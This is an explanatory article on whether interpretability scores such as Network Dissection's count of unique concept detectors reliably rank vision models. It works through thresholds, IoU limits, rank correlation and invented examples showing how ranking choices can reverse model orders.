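# Do interpretability scores for vision models rank them reliably by how well people can understand them?

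## What it takes to rank vision models by how well they can be understood

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs information about it, most often a label such as "cat" or "truck". Programmers don't write its rules by hand; a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are millions of stored numbers, until the model labels a large collection of example images correctly. The resulting model can be very accurate even if nobody can tell how it gets from the pixels to the label. Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell how it does this. In *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) treat interpretability as a property of the model itself, and count one model as more interpretable than another when people find its decisions easier to understand. They say the main obstacle to measuring it is the lack of a ground truth,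 because images come with correct labels but not with correct explanations to compare a model against.

Researchers have tried to rank models anyway, mostly by scoring each model's internal parts. Some compare what a part responds to with a list of labelled concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "red", and count the matches. Others show people examples of what a part responds to and test whether they can predict its response to new images. A later approach replaces the people with a program that estimates how well they would do.

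### Layers, units and activation maps

These parts are easiest to see in a convolutional network, the kind of model that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network's first layer holds several filters, each a block of weights covering 5 by 5 pixels and all three colours. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of its 75 weights by the number underneath, and adds the products and a constant to get one number. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a side of 32, so the results form a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, called the filter's activation map. High values mark the places where the image resembles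 the pattern in the filter.

Six filters produce six maps, and the next layer takes the stack of six as its input, just as the first layer took the three colours. Ten filters of 5 by 5 by 6 produce ten maps of 24 by 24, and later layers repeat the process. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero. Without some such step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear calculation. The last layers combine the maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. After training, first-layer filters tend to pick out edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, while deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

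Each channel of this kind, made up of a filter and the maps it produces, is a unit. More generally, a unit is any single channel or neuron in a network whose response to an image we can record.

Since about 2021, vision transformers have taken over from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers then update every token using information from the others, so a patch of fur can affect the token for a patch of ear on the far side of the image. A unit is now one position in that list. It has a value for every token, and since each patch token belongs to a place in the image, the values still form a grid that can serve as an activation map. The values correspond less closely to places in the image than in a convolutional network, because a token deep in the model may carry information from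 anywhere in the image.

A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data, often without labels, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. It can have any architecture; DINOv2, a foundation model for images, is a vision transformer. A foundation model may not output class scores, but its units still respond to images, so people can score their interpretability in the same way.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

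Many units in vision models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to score. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share a look, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes, they used synthetic images optimized to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern.

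Olah and colleagues argue that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, because a network has more things to represent than it has units. In one layer of InceptionV1 they found a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer had no such unit. Instead, "car" was spread across several units that mostly respond to dogs, which they call superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can still separate them, and sharing leaves units free for other uses. Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random weights at the start of training produce them even when the network has capacity to spare. Newer models have polysemantic units too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows one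 from the last layer of DINOv2 that responds most strongly to images with no evident connection.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on how narrowly we define a concept. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as the single concept "aviation".

This matters for ranking because a unit score gives one number to something that may have several meanings. The unit may also be the wrong thing to score. If "car" is represented by a pattern across many units, it makes more sense to score a direction in the layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of units. Researchers call such a direction a feature. A single unit is the special case in which all the weight falls on one channel. Other features have to be found, for example with a sparse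 autoencoder, a small extra network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

Li, Xiong and their co-authors define interpretability by whether people understand a model's decisions, but a unit score describes the model's components, and no scoring method closes that gap by itself. Olah and colleagues link the two by arguing that once the units on both sides of a connection have clear meanings, the weight between them has a meaning too, and a person can start to read off what the network computes. Polysemantic units make this harder. If two connected units have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. Still, a model full of clear units would score well even if nobody could follow how they interact.

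### From the score of a unit to an order of models

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ranked four convolutional architectures from most to least interpretable: ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. They counted the different concepts that at least one unit matched in each network's last convolutional layer. Producing such a ranking from recorded activations takes several steps, and researchers have to make a choice at each one.

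Measurement starts with a single unit in the model. A researcher shows the model a set of probe images, records the unit's responses, and decides what counts as a strong response and what counts as a match or a correct answer. As Bağcı and colleagues note, the probe images limit which concepts can be found. For example, a researcher cannot identify a violin unit using a collection without violins.

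Next, the researcher has to combine many unit scores into one score for the layer. The method they choose can reverse the models' ranking even when the data stay the same. As an example, we can compare three invented models, assuming that everyone agrees which of their units match a concept.

| Invented model | Units in the layer | Units that match a concept | Different concepts matched | Share of units that match |
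|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60% |
| B | 400 | 120 | 30 | 30% |
| C | 200 | 90 | 40 | 45% |

The order is B, C, A if we rank the models by the number of matching units, and C, B, A if we rank them by the number of different concepts. Ranking by the share of units that match gives A, C, B, the reverse of the first order. Each measure is reasonable. Someone who picks a unit at random and hopes to understand it should care about the share, while someone who wants to know how much of the visual world the layer covers in a form people can understand should care about the number of different concepts.

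To score a whole model from its layers, a researcher must choose which layer to use. Early layers respond to edges and colours in nearly every network and late layers respond to objects, but networks differ in depth, so the sixth layer of one has no clear counterpart in another. Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, where most of the matches with meaningful concepts appear. An average over all layers would be just as easy to compute but would measure something different. The final ranking also depends on which models the researcher includes and on whether a small gap between two scores counts as a difference or a tie.

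### Reliability and validity

Because a ranking depends on so many choices, it can be unreliable or invalid. A measure is reliable if its ranking stays the same when the arbitrary choices in the measurement change. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is how well people can understand a model.

Ranking models alphabetically by name is perfectly reliable, because everybody gets the same order with any probe images and any cutoff, but that order carries no information about understanding. A test can also measure understanding and still be unreliable. For example, a careful test might ask people to study three randomly chosen units from each model and then predict their responses. Averaged over many repetitions, the results would put the models in the right order, but any single run depends so heavily on which units were chosen that a second run would probably produce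 a different order.

Real measures tend to have some of both problems, and one flaw can contribute to both. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept people understand will score badly if that concept is missing from Broden, their collection of labelled images. As long as everyone uses Broden, the same error recurs and the scores look stable, but the ranking may change with a different list of concepts. A longer list would only partly help because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a model may use concepts for which people have no natural description.

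### Comparing two orders

To find out whether two measures agree, or whether one measure agrees with itself after a change of settings, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. It uses only the order of the items and ignores the sizes of the gaps. Rank the models by each measure, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of every model, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

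where $n$ is the number of models. (The formula holds when there are no ties.) The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other.

Here are five more invented models, with the share of correct answers people gave about their units and the number of concepts matched.

| Invented model | Correct answers | Concepts matched | Rank by answers | Rank by concepts | $d^2$ |
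|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.80 | 60 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 0.78 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 0.70 | 70 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 0.65 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With only five models, this is weak evidence that the measures agree, because unrelated measures could easily produce a correlation this strong. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. If the measures were unrelated, each order would be equally likely, and 28 of them give a coefficient of at least 0.7 or at most −0.7. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction by chance alone, is therefore 28/120, or about 0.23.

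With only five models, two measures must rank them identically for their agreement to be significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways. Perfect agreement and perfect reversal are two of these, so a coefficient of exactly 1 has a two-sided p of 2/120, or about 0.017. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the coefficient to 0.9. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* lists five orders that do at least that well, the perfect one and four with one swap each. Including their reversals makes ten, which raises p to 10/120, or about 0.08.

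The requirement is slightly looser with six models. The coefficient must then reach 0.886 for two-sided significance at 0.05, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. Two rankings that differ only by two separate swaps of neighbouring models reach exactly that value. If they differ by one model moving two places, the coefficient is 0.829, which is too low. The threshold falls to 0.700 with nine models and 0.447 with twenty.

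A coefficient below the significance threshold does not show that two measures disagree. With only five models, the invented 0.7 could come from two measures that track each other closely or from two that are unrelated. With many hundreds of models, even a coefficient of 0.1 is significant, so significance gives almost no information about how similar the orders are. The calculation also treats the models as independent. Two versions of the same architecture trained on the same images tend to rank close together on almost any measure, so ten models from three families provide less evidence than ten independent models would.

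A study with only a handful of models may have scored hundreds of units in each. Scoring more units makes a model's average more precise, but hundreds may still be too few to reliably order two models with similar averages. Suppose two models have true average scores of 0.80 and 0.81, and the scores of single units within each model have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 units from each model, each average has a standard error of 0.01, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.014. This is larger than the true difference of 0.01, and a fresh sample of units would put the two models in the wrong order about one time in four.

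Testing ten thousand units per model would settle that particular order, but only for one set of probe images and one way of scoring. A different set of images could raise or lower the scores of every unit in a model together, and averaging over more units does not reduce an error they all share. A researcher who tests three vision transformers and three convolutional networks has only six data points for the claim that transformers are harder to understand, however many units are tested in each model.

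## Network Dissection: counting the units that match a labelled concept

Before 2017, researchers mostly worked out what a unit responds to by looking at the images that activate it most and describing them in words. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, point out that this takes too much human labour for networks as large as ResNet. Network Dissection uses a collection of labelled images instead. It treats each unit as a detector for one concept and measures how much the places where the unit responds strongly overlap with the places where the concept appears.

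### From activation maps to a count

The method needs images already labelled with where each concept appears. The Broden dataset provides 63,305 of them, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

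For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image $x$ and store the unit's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. Pool all the values in those maps and find the level $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit gets its own level, so a unit with large values throughout has no advantage over one with small values.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image. In VGG-16, for example, the last convolutional layer has maps of only 14 by 14. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest original values.
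4. Turn the enlarged map into a mask $M_k(x)$, which contains the pixels whose value reaches $T_k$ and no others.
5. Compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, and compute the IoU for every concept.
6. Find the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

The score in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

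where the bars mean "number of pixels in". The sums run over the dataset before the division, so the result is one ratio for the whole collection and not an average of ratios for single images. A unit that responds to many images without the concept therefore gets a lower score, because those responses enlarge the denominator. The sums leave out images that have no label of the same category as $c$. Many texture images in Broden, for instance, have no object labels, and a dog unit that responded to an unlabelled dog in one of them would otherwise lose points for being right.

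Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in all, and one unit's mask covers 50,000 of them. Every image has object and colour labels, but only 400 images have labels for parts, and the mask covers 30,000 pixels in those 400. With invented counts for four concepts, the calculation looks like this:

| Concept | Pixels in the mask | Pixels with the label | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
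|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 50,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 0.133 |
| wheel | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 42,000 | 0.071 |
| road | 50,000 | 400,000 | 18,000 | 432,000 | 0.042 |
| grey | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 30,000 | 1,520,000 | 0.020 |

The unit scores above 0.04 for three concepts, and the method keeps "car". More of the mask lies on grey pixels (60%) than on cars (40%), but grey scores lowest because most grey pixels lie outside the mask. Even if the whole mask lay on grey pixels, the score would be only 50,000/1,500,000, or 0.033.

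An IoU of 0.133 is typical of a good unit. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, Bau and colleagues show a car unit that scores 0.13 and a road unit that scores 0.15. Their project page shows a train unit in ResNet-152 that scores 0.293. The cutoff of 0.04 is far more lenient. If a unit's mask and the concept cover equal areas, the unit passes when about 8% of each area overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable.

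The last step turns the labelled units into a score for the layer. The rankings use the number of unique detectors, which counts each concept once, however many units detect it. For example, units 144 and 200 in that AlexNet both detect mountains, so they add two to the total number of detectors but only one to the number of unique detectors. In the whole layer, 81 of the 256 units detect objects, covering 40 different objects. Zhou and colleagues argue that the number of unique detectors better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a layer.

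Because each unit keeps only its best label, a polysemantic unit counts as much as one that responds to a single concept. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could be counted as a cat detector, as long as its response to cars did not lower its IoU for "cat" below 0.04. Someone who relied on that label would mistake the unit's response to a car for evidence of a cat.

### The order of architectures and training sets

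Bau and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet or Places. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mostly of single objects. Places has photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and comes in versions with 205 and 365 classes. Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second.

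Both papers suggest, on thin evidence, that deeper networks are more interpretable. DenseNet-161 ranks below the shallower ResNet-152, and GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, ranks below VGG-16. Across the five architectures, the rank correlation between depth and the number of unique detectors is 0.8, with a two-sided p of about 0.13. The networks also differ in many ways besides depth, including the number of units in the layer. VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, and they acknowledge that the plain count might favour large networks.

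The project page ranks networks by training data in the order Places365, Places205, ImageNet, with the most interpretable first. Network Dissection attributes this to scenes containing many objects, so that detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes. For instance, units that detect stoves and sinks help a network recognise a kitchen, even though it was trained without labels for either object.

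The size of this effect depends on the architecture. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper from the same year, give the number of object detectors for two of the architectures:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected | Units per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
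| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

For AlexNet, training on Places gives higher values than training on ImageNet on both counts, by nearly two to one. For ResNet, Places leads by 84 to 75 on different objects, but ImageNet leads by 858 to 774 on the total, so the ranking of training sets depends on whether each object is counted only once. When it is, the gap is only nine objects, and the paper compares just one ResNet trained on each dataset, so it doesn't show how much the number would vary between training runs of the same network.

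ResNet's apparent lead also depends on whether we count detectors or the different objects they detect. Among the ImageNet networks, ResNet has more than 17 times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they detect fewer than four times as many different objects. Most of the extra detectors repeat a concept that another unit already covers. The most common detectors in the ImageNet networks are for dogs.

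Zhou and colleagues also scored 12 networks trained by self-supervision, all but one based on AlexNet. Self-supervision replaces human labels with a task whose answer comes from the data itself, such as putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order or predicting the colours of a black-and-white photograph. All 12 scored well below the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs were all black and white. A network trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame developed some object detectors, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that units for people and cars help with this task because people and cars make noise.

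From these patterns, the authors conclude that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. Consistent with this, when they trained a small ResNet to help write captions for photographs, many object detectors appeared, as one would expect if captions mostly name objects. The low scores of the self-supervised networks, however, apply only to the training tasks of the time. Researchers devised all 12 tasks before 2018, and the tasks differ a good deal from the methods that produced later models such as DINOv2.

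Networks with more detectors also tend to have last layers that are more useful for other tasks. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to recognise 40 kinds of human action, and found that networks with more unique object detectors did better. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, so a correlation across all of them may mostly reflect the gap between the clusters. The most accurate network was the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

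### Changes in training

Architectures differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why their detector counts differ. Bau and colleagues therefore also changed one thing at a time in a single architecture, an AlexNet trained on Places205. They first retrained it three times from different random starting weights. The copies had nearly the same accuracy, about 50.0%, and similar numbers of unique and total detectors. This is the paper's best evidence that the count reflects something stable about a training recipe, although it covers only one architecture.

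They then removed dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%, and the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In another version they added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread over every batch of training images. Accuracy rose to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. They guess that the rescaling lets the network mix concepts across units more freely. In a separate experiment, they show that such mixing lowers the number of detectors without reducing accuracy.

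The published ranking of architectures cannot separate the effect of batch normalization from the effects of other differences, such as depth or width. ResNet and DenseNet, which lead the ranking, use batch normalization throughout, while the original AlexNet and VGG do not. If batch normalization lowers the count in other architectures as it does in AlexNet, some other difference must more than make up for the loss in ResNet and DenseNet.

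In snapshots taken during training, object and part detectors begin to emerge after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million images of Places205. The snapshots show no general progression in which units first detect textures and later objects. Some individual units do change, however. Zhou and colleagues describe one that first detected roads and later detected cars, and another that went from roads to airplanes.

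Some units also change concept when a trained network is retrained for a new task. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar, 47 to one with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. A unit's label can therefore be out of date after further training.

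### How people judged the labels

All these counts depend on the labels being right. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, whose units people had already described in an earlier study. For each unit, three people had looked at the image patches that activated it most, and each had written a short phrase. The researchers took the most common phrase or, if there was no agreement, the one its writer was most confident about.

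New raters first decided whether each of these human descriptions was valid. Units with a valid description counted as interpretable, and only those stayed in the comparison. For these units, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with a word or phrase, and answered yes or no to whether it described most of the regions. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection. They appeared in random order, and raters did not know the source of each one.

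| Convolutional layer of AlexNet | Units with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth (last) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are best in the last layer, which the rankings use, but even there raters rejected 29% of them, compared with 9% of the human labels. The gap varies with the kind of concept. In Zhou and colleagues' last-layer results, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human labels for object units, but 39% and 96% for texture units. This casts some doubt on comparisons between networks with different kinds of detectors. If texture labels are as poor in other networks, the counts for self-supervised networks, which have many texture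 detectors, are less trustworthy than those for networks full of object detectors.

The authors attribute the low figure for the first layer to Broden, whose colour and texture concepts suit only a minority of the units. Some disagreements counted as a "no" are also mild. The method labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk" and a person labelled it "horizontal lines", but both labels fit the images to some extent.

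The 71% figure also excludes the 62 last-layer units without a valid human description. Network Dissection can still label these units, and it counts any whose IoU is above 0.04. The check doesn't show how many of those labels people would accept.

A more serious limitation for ranking is that the raters judged labels from only one network. They saw no units from VGG, GoogLeNet or ResNet, so we can't learn from this check whether people find ResNet's units clearer than AlexNet's. Labelling errors would matter little for the order if they were equally common in every network, but if they were much more common in ResNet than in AlexNet, part of ResNet's lead would consist of labels that people reject. The task was also easy, since a rater can agree that "car" describes 15 highlighted regions without being able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image.

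### The 2020 revision and later use

Three years later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues revised the procedure in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They raised the share of activations that count as strong from 0.5% to 1%, and replaced the human-labelled masks with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. This let them use images without labels. They chose the Places365 validation images, which come from the same source as the studied network's training data but were not used to train it.

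The list of concepts grew to 1,825. It no longer contains scenes or textures, and most of the entries are object parts, because the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object as separate concepts. They write the IoU as a ratio of two probabilities, but its value is unchanged because both pixel counts are divided by the same total. The cutoff stayed at 0.04.

The segmentation model saves labelling work but makes mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. A unit that detects lamps correctly scores lower when the segmentation model misses a lamp, and a unit that makes the same mistakes as the segmentation model scores higher. Because so much changed between the 2017 and 2020 procedures, their counts are not directly comparable.

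In a VGG-16 trained on Places365, the revised method found units for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. One airplane unit has an IoU of only 0.09, but its highest activation in an image separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit with a modest IoU can therefore still be a fairly good detector, perhaps partly because IoU is lower when a unit marks only a piece of an object.

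The 2020 paper also tests whether the network uses these units. The researchers forced chosen units to output zero and measured how well the network could tell one class of scene from the rest. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the other 492 units were removed instead, accuracy was 77.7%. Units that were important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU.

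These experiments are evidence that the labelled units play a part in the network's decisions, and that the labels do not just describe accidental correlations. They support reading a label such as "snow" as a partial account of how this VGG-16 recognises ski resorts. They are not evidence for or against the 2017 ranking, because a network with a high count could still rely heavily on units that match no concept.

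The count is still used, with the same cutoff. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, score features with Broden and accept a label if its IoU exceeds 0.04. They use the count to compare sets of features within one network, whereas Bau and colleagues used it to compare networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, 414 of the 512 ordinary units were detectors, covering 204 different concepts. The 512 features found by their method included slightly fewer detectors, 407, but covered 269 different concepts, so the two counts again rank the two sets in opposite orders.

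About two thirds of the 204 concepts that the ordinary units matched were scenes, the kind of label the network was trained to produce. Doumanoglou and colleagues also report versions of both counts that combine the results for every cutoff from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of 0.04.

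## How the choice of thresholds changes the count

The count in Network Dissection depends on two cutoffs. The activation level usually keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations for its mask, and the minimum IoU is usually 0.04. Raising the minimum IoU removes detectors but leaves every unit's best label unchanged. Changing the activation level redraws all the masks, so it can also change which concept a unit matches best. Zhou and colleagues tried masks holding between 0.25% and 4% of the activations in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. With masks smaller than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. With larger masks, it gave more units colour or texture labels. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but "brown" was the best label for both once the masks were large enough. Zhou and colleagues preferred 0.5% because a tight level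 shows what is specific to each unit. That is a reasonable aim, but "brown" also correctly describes what those two units respond to, and it is a better description over a wider range of activations.

### Which concepts can pass

Together, the two cutoffs limit how large or small a matching concept can be. Suppose the mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and the concept covers a share $c$. The area they have in common cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the area they cover together cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

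$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, c)}{\max(m, c)}$$

If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, its IoU with a concept can reach 0.04 only if the concept covers between 0.02% (0.04 × 0.5%) and 12.5% (0.5% / 0.04) of the pixels. A concept at the upper limit passes only if the whole mask lies on it. If only half of the mask lies on the concept, the concept can cover at most about 6% of the pixels, and if only a fifth does, about 2%.

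The table gives the highest possible IoU for concepts and masks of several sizes.

| Share of pixels with the concept | Mask of 0.25% | Mask of 0.5% | Mask of 1% | Mask of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 9.1% | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0.440 |
| 12.5% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.320 |

The 9.1% row corresponds to a colour of average size, because every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour labels. With the usual mask, a unit whose strongest activations all fall on a colour of that size scores at most 0.055, so it barely passes. If the colour covers 15% of the pixels, such a unit fails. With a 4% mask, it could reach 0.44 for the average colour, which probably partly explains why colour labels became more common when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the masks. The 2020 revision of Network Dissection uses 1% masks, which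 allow concepts that cover from 0.04% to 25% of the pixels.

These limits are approximate, because the share of pixels that a mask covers varies between comparisons. The IoU leaves out images without labels in the concept's category. If the mask of a unit for stripes covers 3% of the pixels in the images with texture labels, any texture that covers between 0.12% and 75% of those pixels could match. If another unit's mask covers only 0.1% of them, the upper limit falls to 2.5%, which is close to the size of an average texture, since 47 textures share those images. For colours the 12.5% limit holds almost exactly, because nearly all the images have colour labels.

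### When a higher minimum IoU reverses the order

Here are two invented models. For each concept with at least one detector at the 0.04 threshold, we take the highest IoU among its detectors. We then sort the concepts by that value.

| Highest IoU for the concept | Concepts in model A | Concepts in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 10 | 16 |
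| Above 0.15 | 4 | 14 |

With a cutoff of 0.04, model A has 60 unique detectors and model B has 50. At 0.06, B leads by 42 to 30, and at 0.10 by 30 to 14. Model A's units match more concepts, but most of the matches are loose. The ranking would be safe from such reversals only if one model had more unique detectors at every cutoff a researcher might reasonably choose.

Bau and colleagues claim that the ranking of their networks is stable across thresholds. But neither they nor Zhou and colleagues report counts at more than one threshold, so readers can't check which values they tried or how close any two networks came to swapping ranks.

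*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) provides some indirect evidence by reporting the average IoU of the labels that Network Dissection assigns. The average is 0.03 in an AlexNet (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.05 in both a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-161 (standard deviation 0.03 for each). Many units therefore score close to the usual cutoff of 0.04, so a small change in the cutoff affects a lot of them. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.05 would reduce the share of units that count from 63% to 50% in the ResNet and from 31% to 16% in the AlexNet.

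The ResNet stays ahead of the AlexNet at both cutoffs, and at 0.10 it would keep about 5% of its units while the AlexNet would keep almost none. This fits Bau and colleagues' claim that the order is stable, at least for networks that are far apart in the ranking. But the ResNet and the DenseNet have the same average and the same spread, so these figures give no reason to expect either to lead at every cutoff. Checking the claim for networks this close would require the missing counts.

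### What the strongest activations leave out

When a unit's strongest activations fall on several concepts, a label that names one concept covers only some of those activations. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the top 0.5% of activations but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the labels reach a maximum length.

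"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses logical formulas of concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises this to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The longest formula shows that the unit responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. The limit that area places on IoU helps to explain the gain. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the unit responds to five kinds of sports field that each cover 0.1%, no single label can score above 0.2, but joining all five with OR gives a concept as large as the mask.

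Some of the formulas also predict how the model behaves. One unit that contributes to the class "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the ResNet-18 changed its prediction to "grotto", and so did several other networks.

A higher IoU doesn't always mean a better description, though. The search can always keep a shorter formula, so raising the maximum length rarely lowers the score. La Rosa and colleagues warn that length can inflate it. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A long chain of ORs can give such a unit a good score without making it easier to understand. The search also skips most possible formulas and may miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses that problem,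 but it still scores formulas by IoU.

Labeling units with formulas instead of single concepts would also change the count of unique detectors. With single concepts, each label that Mu and Andreas found belongs to 2.61 units on average, so 512 units have about 196 different labels. With formulas of up to three concepts, the average is 1.03, so the same units have about 497 different labels, even though the network and its masks haven't changed. If every distinct formula counted as a new concept, the number of unique detectors would nearly equal the number of units whose IoU passes the cutoff.

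La Rosa and colleagues changed the activation level instead. They point out that a single high level could make a layer look uninterpretable when its units have clear meanings at lower activations, or the reverse. Their method sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges of similar values and searches for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. In the ResNet-18, unit 455 responds to streets in all five ranges, in more specific settings as the activation rises. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They inspected 128 units by hand and found that about 85% had unrelated labels across their five ranges. They call this judgement subjective. It also uses a stricter standard than Mu and Andreas's 31%, because a unit has to make sense at every level of activation.

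The lowest activations mostly have uninformative labels, such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in every range of untrained networks, so they treat it as the search's default output when a unit isn't responding to anything in particular. In the ResNet-18, 93% of units had such a label in the lowest range and 37% in the next one, but hardly any did in the top three. The lowest range also had the highest average IoU, 0.27, because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. A minimum IoU of 0.04 would therefore let uninformative labels through in that range.

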